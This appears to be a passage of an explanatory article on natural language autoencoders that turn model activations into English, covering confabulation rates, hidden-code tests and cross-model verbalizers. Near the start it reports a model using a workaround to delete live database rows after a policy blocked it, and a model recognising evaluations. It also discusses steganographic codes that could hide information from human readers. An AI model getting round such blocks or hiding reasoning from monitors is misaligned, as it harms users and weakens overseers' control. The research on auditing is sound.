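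In another task, the model could leave notes for its future sessions, and descriptions of its activations during the task mentioned self-preservation. Anthropic points out that the phrases were in the third person, such as "authoritative self-preservation document", and did not express a wish to survive, and it does not consider them concerning by themselves. Such notes preserve information between sessions, so the verbalizer may use the term even if the model has no motive to preserve itself.

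In the last example, Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a live database, but a policy blocked the deletion. The model considered leaving the step to the user, but instead used a workaround without asking. Just before that, the descriptions suggested that the user had already approved, but the transcript contains no approval. If the descriptions are right, the model wrongly believed it had permission, and developers might train it to check more carefully. A model that knew it had no permission would need a different remedy. But the verbalizer could also have invented the approval, since users often approve such steps in similar transcripts.

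Anthropic presents only the descriptions and transcripts for these examples, with no steering experiment or second interpretability method. The six themes don't indicate how common the behaviours are, because the transcripts were already suspicious and the investigator had instructions to look for hidden reasoning.

The same card reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5. In 9.8% of runs of one evaluation, the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, but when asked directly, it could reliably distinguish the institute's evaluations from real use. The institute is unsure whether models can act on such awareness without voicing it, though some evidence suggests that they can. It therefore can't be confident that the model's good behaviour in the tests would carry over to real use.

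## Tests of whether the English text is true

Several of the audit findings depend on short phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", and there is no record of the model's thoughts to check them against. But NLA descriptions also contain many claims about the text the model was reading, which can be checked against that text. These checks measure how often the verbalizer's claims about the text are made up, though its claims about the model's thinking could be more or less accurate.

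### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims, judged whether the document supported them, and sorted them by how specific they were. For a document about Korean history, a claim about the theme might be that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, a claim about an entity that it mentions someone named Jungjong, and a claim about a detail that it contains an exact quotation.

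Claims about themes were right much more often than claims about entities or details. Researchers who later trained autoencoders on a smaller model give Anthropic's rates as 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. Haiku misjudged some claims, so the exact rates are less certain than the large gap between themes and the other two categories.

Most of the false claims were still related to the document's subject. One description mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean name for the Joseon dynasty's official annals. That name did not appear in the document, but the subject was right, so the verbalizer may have filled in a likely source.

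Claims that recur are also more reliable. When the researchers generated descriptions at the last ten tokens of each document, true claims at the final token had appeared at the earlier ones more often than false claims had. This may be partly because the subject of a passage stays the same from one token to the next, so themes recur more than details do. The ten activations also come from almost the same text, so a verbalizer that names the wrong dynasty at one token could easily name it at all ten.

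The autoencoders that Anthropic released for open-weight models seem to do considerably worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had another language model label each claim in the autoencoders' descriptions as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or neither. The source text did not support 93% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B, and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. One source text identifies Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis and then offers two more.

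These rates probably overstate the problem a little, because correct claims about the model's plans also count as unsupported if the text does not mention them. For example, the claims about a rabbit that appeared in descriptions before Claude had written the word would have counted as unsupported.

Descriptions full of false claims can still be informative. Lek and colleagues gave a judge model nothing but a description and asked it to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates. With the released autoencoders, it was right 97–99% of the time. A harder test used pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with a question about who lent the book. The score is

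$$\log\frac{p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{description of this text})}{p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{description of the other text})}$$

A description that mentions only a loan scores 0. In new training runs on three open-weight models, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps. At 2.4, the right description makes the correct answer about eleven times as likely as the wrong one does. The text evidently preserves some of the relations between people and things, even when the names are wrong.

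### Removing and changing claims

A claim that has nothing to do with the activation should not help the reconstructor much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much the error grew. The error grew more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more when they deleted false claims related to the document than unrelated false ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

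Another experiment suggests that false details, taken together, have a large effect on the FVE. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post from July 2026, concerns an autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B. The input text did not support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions. The author took 400 descriptions and replaced these details with others of the same kind, so that Bing Maps became Stripe and Redmond became Austin. This lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and styles but keeping the details lowered it by only 0.072. The gap was larger for Anthropic's released autoencoders, where the decreases were 0.394 and 0.103.

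A wrong detail can evidently still be informative. If the text mentions Mike and the verbalizer writes "James", the reconstructor can still infer that the text is about a man with a common English name. But the author also replaced quotations, which often match the end of the text, so some of the loss may come from removing correct quotations.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a stricter test on the released pair for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor received an original description and a version with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstruction from the original was closer to the real activation only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance with 35 conversations. When the original was instead compared with descriptions of other conversations, its reconstruction was closer in all 320 comparisons.

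Geometry explains why one claim makes so little difference. The original reconstruction misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word turns the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but at nearly a right angle to the existing error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error $\theta$ would satisfy

$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which makes it only about 0.06 degrees larger than before. An accurate paraphrase increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to a change of wording than to a false claim.

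The experiment assumes that the original descriptions were true, but Lek and colleagues found no support for 93% of the claims in descriptions from what appears to be the same pair. Many of the comparisons may have been between two invented claims. If so, a score near 50% would be unsurprising. The result still shows that readers should not expect to detect a single false claim from the reconstruction score.

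### Looking for a hidden code

The reconstructor might also rely on steganography. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "begins" when the model was about to produce a number and "starts" otherwise, the reconstructor could learn to use the difference, but a human reader would not notice it.

Rewriting the description should destroy such a code. A paraphrase would mix up the two words, and a French translation would probably turn both into "commence". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased and translated the descriptions from their Claude autoencoders, and also shuffled the order of the paragraphs. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This suggests that not much of the information was in the exact wording or the order of the paragraphs.

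Two other kinds of rewriting did lower the FVE substantially: summarising the description in two or three sentences, and removing its contradictions. Both delete information, so they would lower the FVE even if the text contained no hidden code. But the second result is a little awkward for human readers, who would normally resolve a contradiction by choosing one side, because the reconstructor may get something useful from both sides.

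*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result for the Qwen pair. When an outside model paraphrased the text, the reconstruction typically moved by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. Shuffling the individual words moved it by 15.2%, but this is little evidence of a code because shuffling also destroys ordinary grammar. About 5% of the paraphrases moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and reading them did not reveal why. The outside model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may have shared some of the pair's tendencies.

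Paraphrasing or translating the text can reveal a code in its wording but not one in its meaning. If the verbalizer always wrote "cat" for "dog", a French translation would contain "chat", and the reconstructor could still turn it into the vector for a dog. A good paraphrase would also keep the false meaning. Researchers can test whether training prevents such a convention by initializing an autoencoder to produce false descriptions and checking whether training corrects them.

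### Planting praise of Carthage

In a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers changed what Claude wrote for the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code but only 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's configuration. With ordinary summaries, the autoencoder finished training with an FVE of 0.70, compared with about 0.75 for Anthropic's.

The first test added the same irrelevant sentence to every summary, which called for the destruction of Carthage in imitation of the Roman senator Cato. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, removed it completely.

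The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so dropping it left more room for words that varied with the activation. This benefit evidently outweighed the penalty for drifting from the warm start.

Next, the researchers had Claude write praise for Carthage into the summaries themselves. One summary compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. This praise was harder to remove because it was in sentences that also contained useful information. Even so, only 9% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, one of them referring to Carthage College, and neither praised it.

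If Claude's summaries often mentioned a subject unrelated to the text, training would probably remove that bias. But a bias that varies with the text could survive. For example, if the summaries described every model that refuses a request as "afraid of punishment", the phrase would help the reconstructor recognise refusals. Training would then tend to keep the phrase, whether or not it was true.

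### Starting from false descriptions

The third version tested whether training would correct statements that were false but related to the text. The researchers told Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then write something related to them but untrue. For an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal. Some of what Claude wrote was still true, and it almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly.

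Claude Opus 4.8 split descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with generous partial credit. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the passage, because they couldn't check whether it was true of the model's computation.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
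| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders end up reconstructing activations almost equally well, although more than 99% of the second one's claims are implausible. An FVE of about 0.7 therefore can't establish that a description is true, or even mostly true. Training made the false descriptions slightly more plausible and the normal ones much less plausible.

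The drift penalty may explain part of the remaining difference, since it keeps each verbalizer near its own warm start. Without the penalty, the second verbalizer might have moved further towards the truth, or both might have moved towards gibberish.

One test passage recommends partner-resistance exercises after a session on a machine, and breaks off at "exer". The normal verbalizer described it as marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly and disabled people. The verbalizer that had learned from false examples described a book about designing exercise programmes for rehabilitation. Both quoted "exer" correctly and invented nearly everything else. The normal verbalizer's description was somewhat better, but a reader with only the two descriptions might struggle to tell which verbalizer was which.

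### How false text can give a good reconstruction

One of the researchers' two explanations is that a few true fragments are enough, above all in the final paragraph, which describes the last token. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two made little difference. The researchers also tried keeping only the final paragraph of Claude's summaries for the warm start. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, close to the normal 0.70.

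Claims that count as false can also contain true details. In the textile example, Claude correctly gave the last word as "wheat" but said it ended a digression about Japanese pottery. A judge would probably reject the whole claim, although "wheat" is useful to the reconstructor. The result also fits the earlier finding that the last 64 tokens of the input are enough for an FVE of 0.81 on this model.

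If this explanation is right, training does little to make the rest of the description accurate. This is a serious problem for auditing, because a claim about a user's nationality or a hidden motive could easily appear in one of the earlier paragraphs, and the verbalizer could get it wrong with little effect on its reward.

The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about folk crafts and medieval monasteries for texts about libraries, the reconstructor can infer the subject from the invention. The researchers suggest that the connection could also be much less obvious, as in experiments on subliminal learning. In these, a model that prefers a certain animal generates lists of numbers, and another model trained on the numbers acquires the same preference.

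Both explanations may be partly right, but the first has more direct support, since the final paragraph alone was nearly sufficient. Under the second, the meaning of the text would contain a code that paraphrasing and French translation would leave intact. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the final paragraph of each false description and replace the rest with inventions taken from other passages. If the FVE hardly changed, the pattern in the inventions could not matter much.

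These experiments used one fairly small, dated model and a small set of documents. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims were far more accurate, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. A more capable verbalizer might be better at describing what an activation contains, or it might just guess better. The Qwen results show that the training objective allows most of an autoencoder's output to be false, but not that this is the case for an autoencoder for Claude.

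### Whether training makes the text less true

On the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage fabrication. They add that one might have expected the rate to fall, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

The trend is different in the open-weight models. Plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% in the normal Qwen run, and Lek and colleagues found that the share of unsupported claims rose as they trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They combined this share with the number of writing defects into one index, which had a correlation of between 0.78 and 0.96 with FVE. The rise in unsupported claims is more important than this correlation, which proves little because any two quantities that rise over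 the same training run will be correlated.

Differences in the target models, training data or description length might explain why one trend is flat and the other is not. The Claude autoencoders could write up to about 500 tokens, while the Qwen descriptions had a limit of 150. The studies also used different judges, but this doesn't easily explain the difference in trends, because each study presumably kept the same judge throughout.

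Another possibility is that the effect of training depends on how much the false details help the reconstructor. Training should leave unhelpful ones about as common as before, but if "James" helps more than "a man" does, training will favour specific names even when they are wrong. The large drop in FVE when details were swapped suggests that this happens on at least some open-weight models.

Lek and colleagues think the reward is partly to blame, because it judges a description by a single predicted vector. When all activations have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve after reading a description $z$ is

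$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-u\rVert^2\mid z\right] = 2-2\,\bigl\lVert\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\bigr\rVert$$

The best possible reconstruction error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so the best possible error is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer would therefore get no reward for a true and useful statement.

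Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the original as right, so it earns a reward. After training, 72% of claims were unsupported for Qwen, compared with 84% for an ordinary autoencoder that they trained themselves. The corresponding figures were 61% and 78% for Gemma, and 73% and 81% for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful to the judge model, but most of their claims were still unsupported. A more direct remedy is to reward claims that researchers can verify, which Bazzani and Mossing and the forum post's author have both tried with some success.

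### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description can be wrong about what the model is doing even if everything it says about the input is true. Šekrst and Geld make this objection by distinguishing identifying clauses, which pick out the activation, from characterizing clauses, which explain what it does. In their example of a state that softens bad news, an identifying clause gives the words that trigger the state, and a characterizing clause describes the decision to soften the news. The reconstruction score depends only on how these clauses change the reconstructed vector.

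They interpret the deletion experiment the same way. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test characterizing clauses. If the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, rather than whether it is true, related false claims should matter more than unrelated ones, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they do. True claims would matter most simply because they tend to be closest. The autoencoder trained on false descriptions supports this view more strongly, since it scored almost as well with hardly any true claims.

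The editing experiments seem to count against the objection. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed Claude's rhyme, and changing "reward" to "penalty" changed its choice of number, so some words in the descriptions are connected to what Claude does. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the new word leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and that researchers learn what this region does by steering the model and watching its output, not from the reconstruction score. They also question whether the second edit changed a belief, because a representation of the task's instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, might respond to steering in the same way.

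This reply seems right about the score, but the edits show that the reconstructor interpreted English words roughly as people do, at least in these cases. If it had learned a scrambled vocabulary, "mouse" should have produced some unrelated rhyme. That still doesn't mean the verbalizer's original statement was true. A useful test would be to try the same kind of edit with an autoencoder trained on false descriptions. If steering worked equally well there, successful edits would be poor evidence that the unedited text was true.

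### Hypotheses and independent checks

Anthropic announced the method as one that "does speak for itself—literally". The technical paper more cautiously recommends treating the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means, as the auditors did with the replies in Russian and the answer of 491.

Šekrst and Geld agree that this is sensible, but argue that it works best for ordinary behaviour, which leaves evidence in the training data or responds to steering. People want the tool for detecting hidden goals or unspoken suspicions of being tested, which are much harder to verify. Šekrst and Geld argue that hypotheses about these may never be confirmed. They also worry that a regulator could treat the absence of a worrying description as proof that nothing is wrong.

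The problem has been compared to experiments on choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Many participants did not notice and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded much like those for real choices. The researchers could detect the mistake only because they had recorded the original choice, but an auditor has no such record of what a model believed.

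The argument is strong, but it may understate what an auditor can do. Nobody can observe a hidden motive directly, but an auditor can test predictions based on a description of it. If a model appears to exploit known errors in reward models, the auditor can search for documents about such errors, or invent a new error and see whether the model exploits that too. Failed predictions would rule out many false descriptions.

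It is harder to tell apart two descriptions that predict the same behaviour. Šekrst and Geld point out that a model sensitive to artificial-looking prompts would pass the same checks as one that believes it is in a test. Sometimes the difference hardly matters, because a developer who finds that a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial has reason to distrust the test under either description.

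Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using the descriptions as evidence. Auditors should test a sample of the characterizing clauses against the model's behaviour, by editing a clause and steering the model with the resulting change. They should report identifying and characterizing clauses separately, so readers know which part the reconstruction score supports. They should also publish the rate of false claims about the input and assume that claims about the model's processing are wrong at least as often. This assumption is cautious, since nobody knows how the two rates compare. The steering test needs a comparison with unrelated edits, like the one for the maths problems.

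Bazzani and Mossing built a test in which researchers know what caused a model's mistake. Qwen3-8B answers 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model gets the last question wrong, the researchers run it again without the misleading square to check whether the square caused the mistake. A judge then has to work out the cause from an NLA description of the activation at that square.

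Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes that Bazzani and Mossing made to the method raised them substantially. They also cite a study in which Karvonen and colleagues tested how well methods that read activations predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several of these methods, including NLAs, did no better than predictions made from the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, a better verbalizer would not solve the problem, and auditors would still have to change the input and rerun the model.

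## One readable language for several models

Most of the verbalizers described so far translate the activations of one model. An interlingua in the strict sense serves many languages, so the equivalent here would be one readable code for many networks. English is expressive enough to be that code, but a verbalizer trained on Llama's activations cannot translate a vector from Gemma, because each model has its own activation space.

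### One decoder, one adapter per model

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes UAV, a system in which one language model, the decoder, answers questions about the activations of several others, the donors. The donors came from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families and had 4 to 34 billion parameters. The decoder was usually Qwen3-4B.

The researchers train an adapter for each donor layer they want to read. It turns an activation into vectors the decoder can use in place of words. An activation from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, while Qwen3-4B's word vectors have 2,560. The adapter multiplies the Llama activation by a matrix to get eight vectors of length 2,560. It then uses 64 learned vectors to gather information from these eight by attention, and the resulting 64 vectors go at the start of Qwen's prompt. A donor with longer activations only needs a wider matrix.

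Training has two stages. In the first, Qwen stays unchanged while the adapter learns to produce vectors from which Qwen can reproduce the text the donor was reading, of at most 64 tokens. In the second, the adapter and a small set of weights added to Qwen are trained together on about 950,000 questions and answers about such texts. To add another donor, the researchers can train only a new adapter and reuse Qwen and its added weights unchanged.

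They tested UAV on 1,500 questions about short texts. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer:

| Method | Qwen3-4B's activations | Llama-3.1-8B's activations |
|---|---|---|
| UAV, model explains itself | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| UAV, Qwen explains Llama | – | 0.369 |
| UAV, only the adapter is new | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| LatentQA's method, model explains itself | 0.327 | 0.370 |
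| Activation oracle, model explains itself | 0.234 | 0.362 |
| Patchscopes, model explains itself | −0.190 | −0.147 |

Qwen explains Llama's activations about as well as Llama does with the two older training methods. With full training, the same decoder scored 0.354 and 0.355 on two Gemma models and 0.377 on Yi-1.5-34B.

The Qwen scores make the result for new adapters look better than it is, because the decoder there is Qwen itself and only its added weights came from training on Llama. The Llama column is a better test of an unfamiliar model, and there the score drops from 0.369 to 0.346, below every other trained method. Even so, no donor is fully unseen, because the researchers must run a new model on the training texts and fit an adapter before the decoder can read anything from it.

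Sharing a decoder saves computation. Researchers can store the donor's activations beforehand, so the large donor doesn't have to stay in memory during training. One pass through the data for both stages took 14.3 GPU-hours with the 4-billion-parameter decoder, compared with 33.6 when a 12-billion-parameter model explained itself. The smaller decoder's loss was only slightly higher. However, each adapter has about 241 million parameters, more than the 132 million added to the decoder. Reading three layers in each of five models would take fifteen adapters with about 3.6 billion parameters in all, nearly as many as the decoder.

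The answers are often wrong in detail. Two language models compared samples of 50 answers with the source text and scored them from 0 to 5 for topic and for detail. On factual questions, 64–70% of the answers scored at least 3 for topic and 24–30% did for detail. On questions about the gist of a text, the figures were 8–16% for topic and 4–6% for detail. In one case, the source text reported that Syria had moved some of its security forces out of parts of Lebanon, but the answer described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp to keep Palestinians out.

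UAV also translates in only one direction, while an interlingua has to work in both. A full translation would describe a Llama activation in English, then use a reconstructor for Gemma to turn the description into the vector Gemma would have computed for the same text. This would be a demanding test of English as an interlingua, because the description would have to work for a model that had no part in writing it.

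### Reusing an autoencoder on a model's descendants

Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes far longer than fitting an adapter, so it would be useful if one NLA worked on several closely related models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests Anthropic's four released NLAs on fine-tuned versions of their target models. Each target model has 20 versions that conceal a secret word, like those used to test activation oracles.

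They compared the FVE for each version with the FVE for the original model. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(h_{\text{fine-tuned}},\, h_{\text{original}})}{\sigma^2}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error between the two models' activations for the same token, after rescaling both to a fixed length. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts, so a shift of 1 is about as large as the usual spread between unrelated prompts.

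| Original model | Shift, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

Only Llama's NLA lost much performance, but all of these versions had been fine-tuned lightly and for a narrow purpose. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had changed too much after training on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

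Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the shift before reusing an NLA. This takes little compute, but the shift is only a rough warning sign. Gemma-3-27B's activations shifted quite far with little loss, and for the Qwen versions the shift did not predict the change in FVE at all.

### Arithmetic on vectors and words

An NLA that works on both models might also be able to describe how they differ. A researcher could subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and give the result to the verbalizer. But the verbalizer was trained only on whole activations, so its description of the difference will be useful only if arithmetic on the vectors produces corresponding changes in the text.

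Analogies are a simple test of this. Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq, so starting from Greece, removing Athens and adding Baghdad should give Iraq. Suppose activations have three numbers. The first is 3 for a country and 0 for a city, the second is 2 for anything Greek and −2 for anything Iraqi, and the third is 5 in every activation. Then

$$\underbrace{[3,2,5]}_{\text{Greece}} - \underbrace{[0,2,5]}_{\text{Athens}} + \underbrace{[0,-2,5]}_{\text{Baghdad}} = [3,-2,5]$$

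The result is the vector for an Iraqi country, and a verbalizer that respects the arithmetic should write "Iraq".

Blasi Núñez and colleagues built 30,176 such combinations from a standard set of analogies, which also covers currencies, family relations and grammar. When the combinations used activations at the words themselves, 80–87% of the verbalizers' descriptions mentioned the target, depending on the model. The descriptions almost never mentioned the word in the position of "Athens", but 27–34% mentioned the word in the position of "Greece" and 45–78% mentioned the word in the position of "Baghdad".

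A verbalizer might mention Iraq when given Baghdad alone. To control for this, the researchers kept only the analogies in which descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the target. The combined vector still produced the target 77–82% of the time, which is good evidence that the combination matters. Another useful test would be to measure how often the verbalizers mention Iraq when given Greece plus Baghdad without the subtraction, since a country and an Iraqi city may be enough to suggest it.

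The rate depended heavily on the position of the activation. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, just after the word, it ranged from 54% for Qwen to 93% for Llama. One token later, at the name of the role, it was close to zero for all four models.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

A difference between two models is harder to describe than an analogy. In the example, adding two activations and subtracting one leaves the shared third number at 5, so the result still looks like an ordinary activation. Subtracting Athens from Greece gives [3, 0, 0], which no longer contains the shared part. The researchers think this makes differences unlike the activations an NLA normally receives.

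Even so, the descriptions of the differences included the secret word for most of the fine-tuned versions. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. Activations at these tokens don't depend on what the user asks, so an auditor wouldn't have to design a revealing prompt or let the model write anything.

Some of these successes are weak evidence that the verbalizer detected the secret word. For Qwen, it mentioned "book" 40% of the time when the secret was a different word, so it would often have mentioned "book" for the version that concealed that word even without detecting it. An auditor should therefore compare a description with those for other fine-tuned versions before relying on it.

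Further training on differences helped Qwen much more than Gemma. This training added a bonus to the reconstruction reward whenever a description contained the right word. On seven secret words kept out of training, the average rate of correct mentions rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. With half the bonus, Qwen's verbalizer learned to write about hints and secrets at nearly every token, without much lasting improvement in naming the word.

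Broader changes were harder to identify. In another test, an AI agent had to work out what three versions of Qwen had learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. On a scale from 1 to 5, its reports averaged 2.67 with NLA descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with a method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA descriptions usually opened with a genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only in passing, so the agent tended to mistake the genre for the main finding.

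### A shared code that people cannot read

Both UAV and the NLAs need text to connect activations with English. This may be unnecessary if the aim is only to translate between models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model to another without any examples of the same text embedded by both. A text embedding is one vector that represents a whole passage, usually for search. It is a model's final output, whereas most methods in this field read activations from the middle of a network.

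Translation without matching examples is possible if the models arrange texts in similar patterns. Suppose one model represents each text with a single number, and puts texts about dogs at 0, cats at 1 and tax law at 5. Another model puts texts about the same topics at 4, 8 and 9, but we don't know which topic is at which number. The gaps are 1 and 4 in the first model and 4 and 1 in the second, so the topics match only if the order is reversed, with dogs at 9, cats at 8 and tax law at 4. If the first model had used 0, 1 and 2 and the second 7, 8 and 9, two matches would have worked equally well, and one of them would have swapped dogs with tax law.

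The method, vec2vec, looks for such a match in hundreds of dimensions. An input adapter $A_1$ maps the first model's embeddings into a common space, a shared network $T$ processes them there, and an output adapter $B_2$ maps the result to the second model:

$$F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1$$

A similar chain, $F_2$, translates in the other direction. Like an NLA, the system is trained on round trips, so $F_2(F_1(x))$ should be close to $x$. A translation could meet this requirement even if it swapped dogs with tax law, as long as the return translation swapped them back. The system is therefore also trained to preserve the similarities between texts. In addition, it is trained against discriminators, which are networks trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones and, in the common space, embeddings of one model from those of the other. When Jha and colleagues removed any one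 of the round-trip requirement, the similarity requirement or the discriminators in the common space, the results fell to about chance.

The researchers trained each system on a million passages for one model and a million different ones for the other. Among five text-only models, the translated embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.74–0.92 to the correct one, and the correct one was the closest of 8,192 candidates 82–100% of the time. Without translation, embeddings from models built on different base networks had a similarity of about zero. The method did worse on unfamiliar material, and for some pairs of models it found the correct embedding for medical records only 1% of the time. It also did much worse with CLIP, a model trained on both images and text. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts for each pair.

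This is strong evidence that these models arrange texts in similar ways, but it doesn't make the common space readable. Each point in that space is still a list of numbers, and as in the residual stream, the individual numbers need not mean anything.

Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 emails into the space of a model they knew, then applied an existing tool that guesses a text from its embedding. For some pairs of models, a judge found that the guesses revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails. For example, for an email about an expense report awaiting approval, the tool guessed a sentence about an upcoming expense statement. The existing tool produced all of the readable text. A common space could let many models share one such tool, but someone would still have to build it.

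### Whether networks converge

Jha and colleagues based their method on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even between image models and text models, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents images, text and brain activity as different projections of that reality. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version of the hypothesis, that networks with the same kind of data and the same training objective have representations similar enough to learn a translation between them without matched examples.

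The evidence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among a set of inputs in two models. Another counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large models can score higher on such measures even when they have nothing in common.

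One reason is the length of the vectors. For two unrelated sets of random vectors of length $d$ and a sample of $n$ inputs, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.5 for vectors of length 1,000 and 0.8 for vectors of length 4,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect on them should be smaller. The neighbour measure is much less affected. If each input has $k$ neighbours, chance agreement is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the length of the vectors, or about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs.

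The other reason is that larger models tend to have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so extra layers give more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, while two 80-layer models offer 6,400.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling how inputs are paired and repeating the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They then count only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually produces. After this correction, overall similarity largely stops growing with model size. Different models still place the same inputs near each other, even when one model processes images and the other text, but the distances between those neighbours do not match. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

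Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score over many layers can remove the trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relations between inputs converge beyond local neighbourhoods, but that this convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. All three studies are consistent with models agreeing on which inputs are related, but none gives much support to the idea that the distances match closely.

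Other researchers question what the similarity means. In a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and only 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity may therefore come from shared architecture, although the bias that Gröger and colleagues describe could also inflate these figures. Agreement was strongest in the layers that process the input and on problems too hard for the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that a correlation between two models does not establish what either represents.

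Jha and colleagues' results are compatible with most of this. Developers train embedding models specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together, so agreement between these models is less surprising than agreement between activations from the middle layers of two chatbots would be.

### Concepts that the decoder lacks

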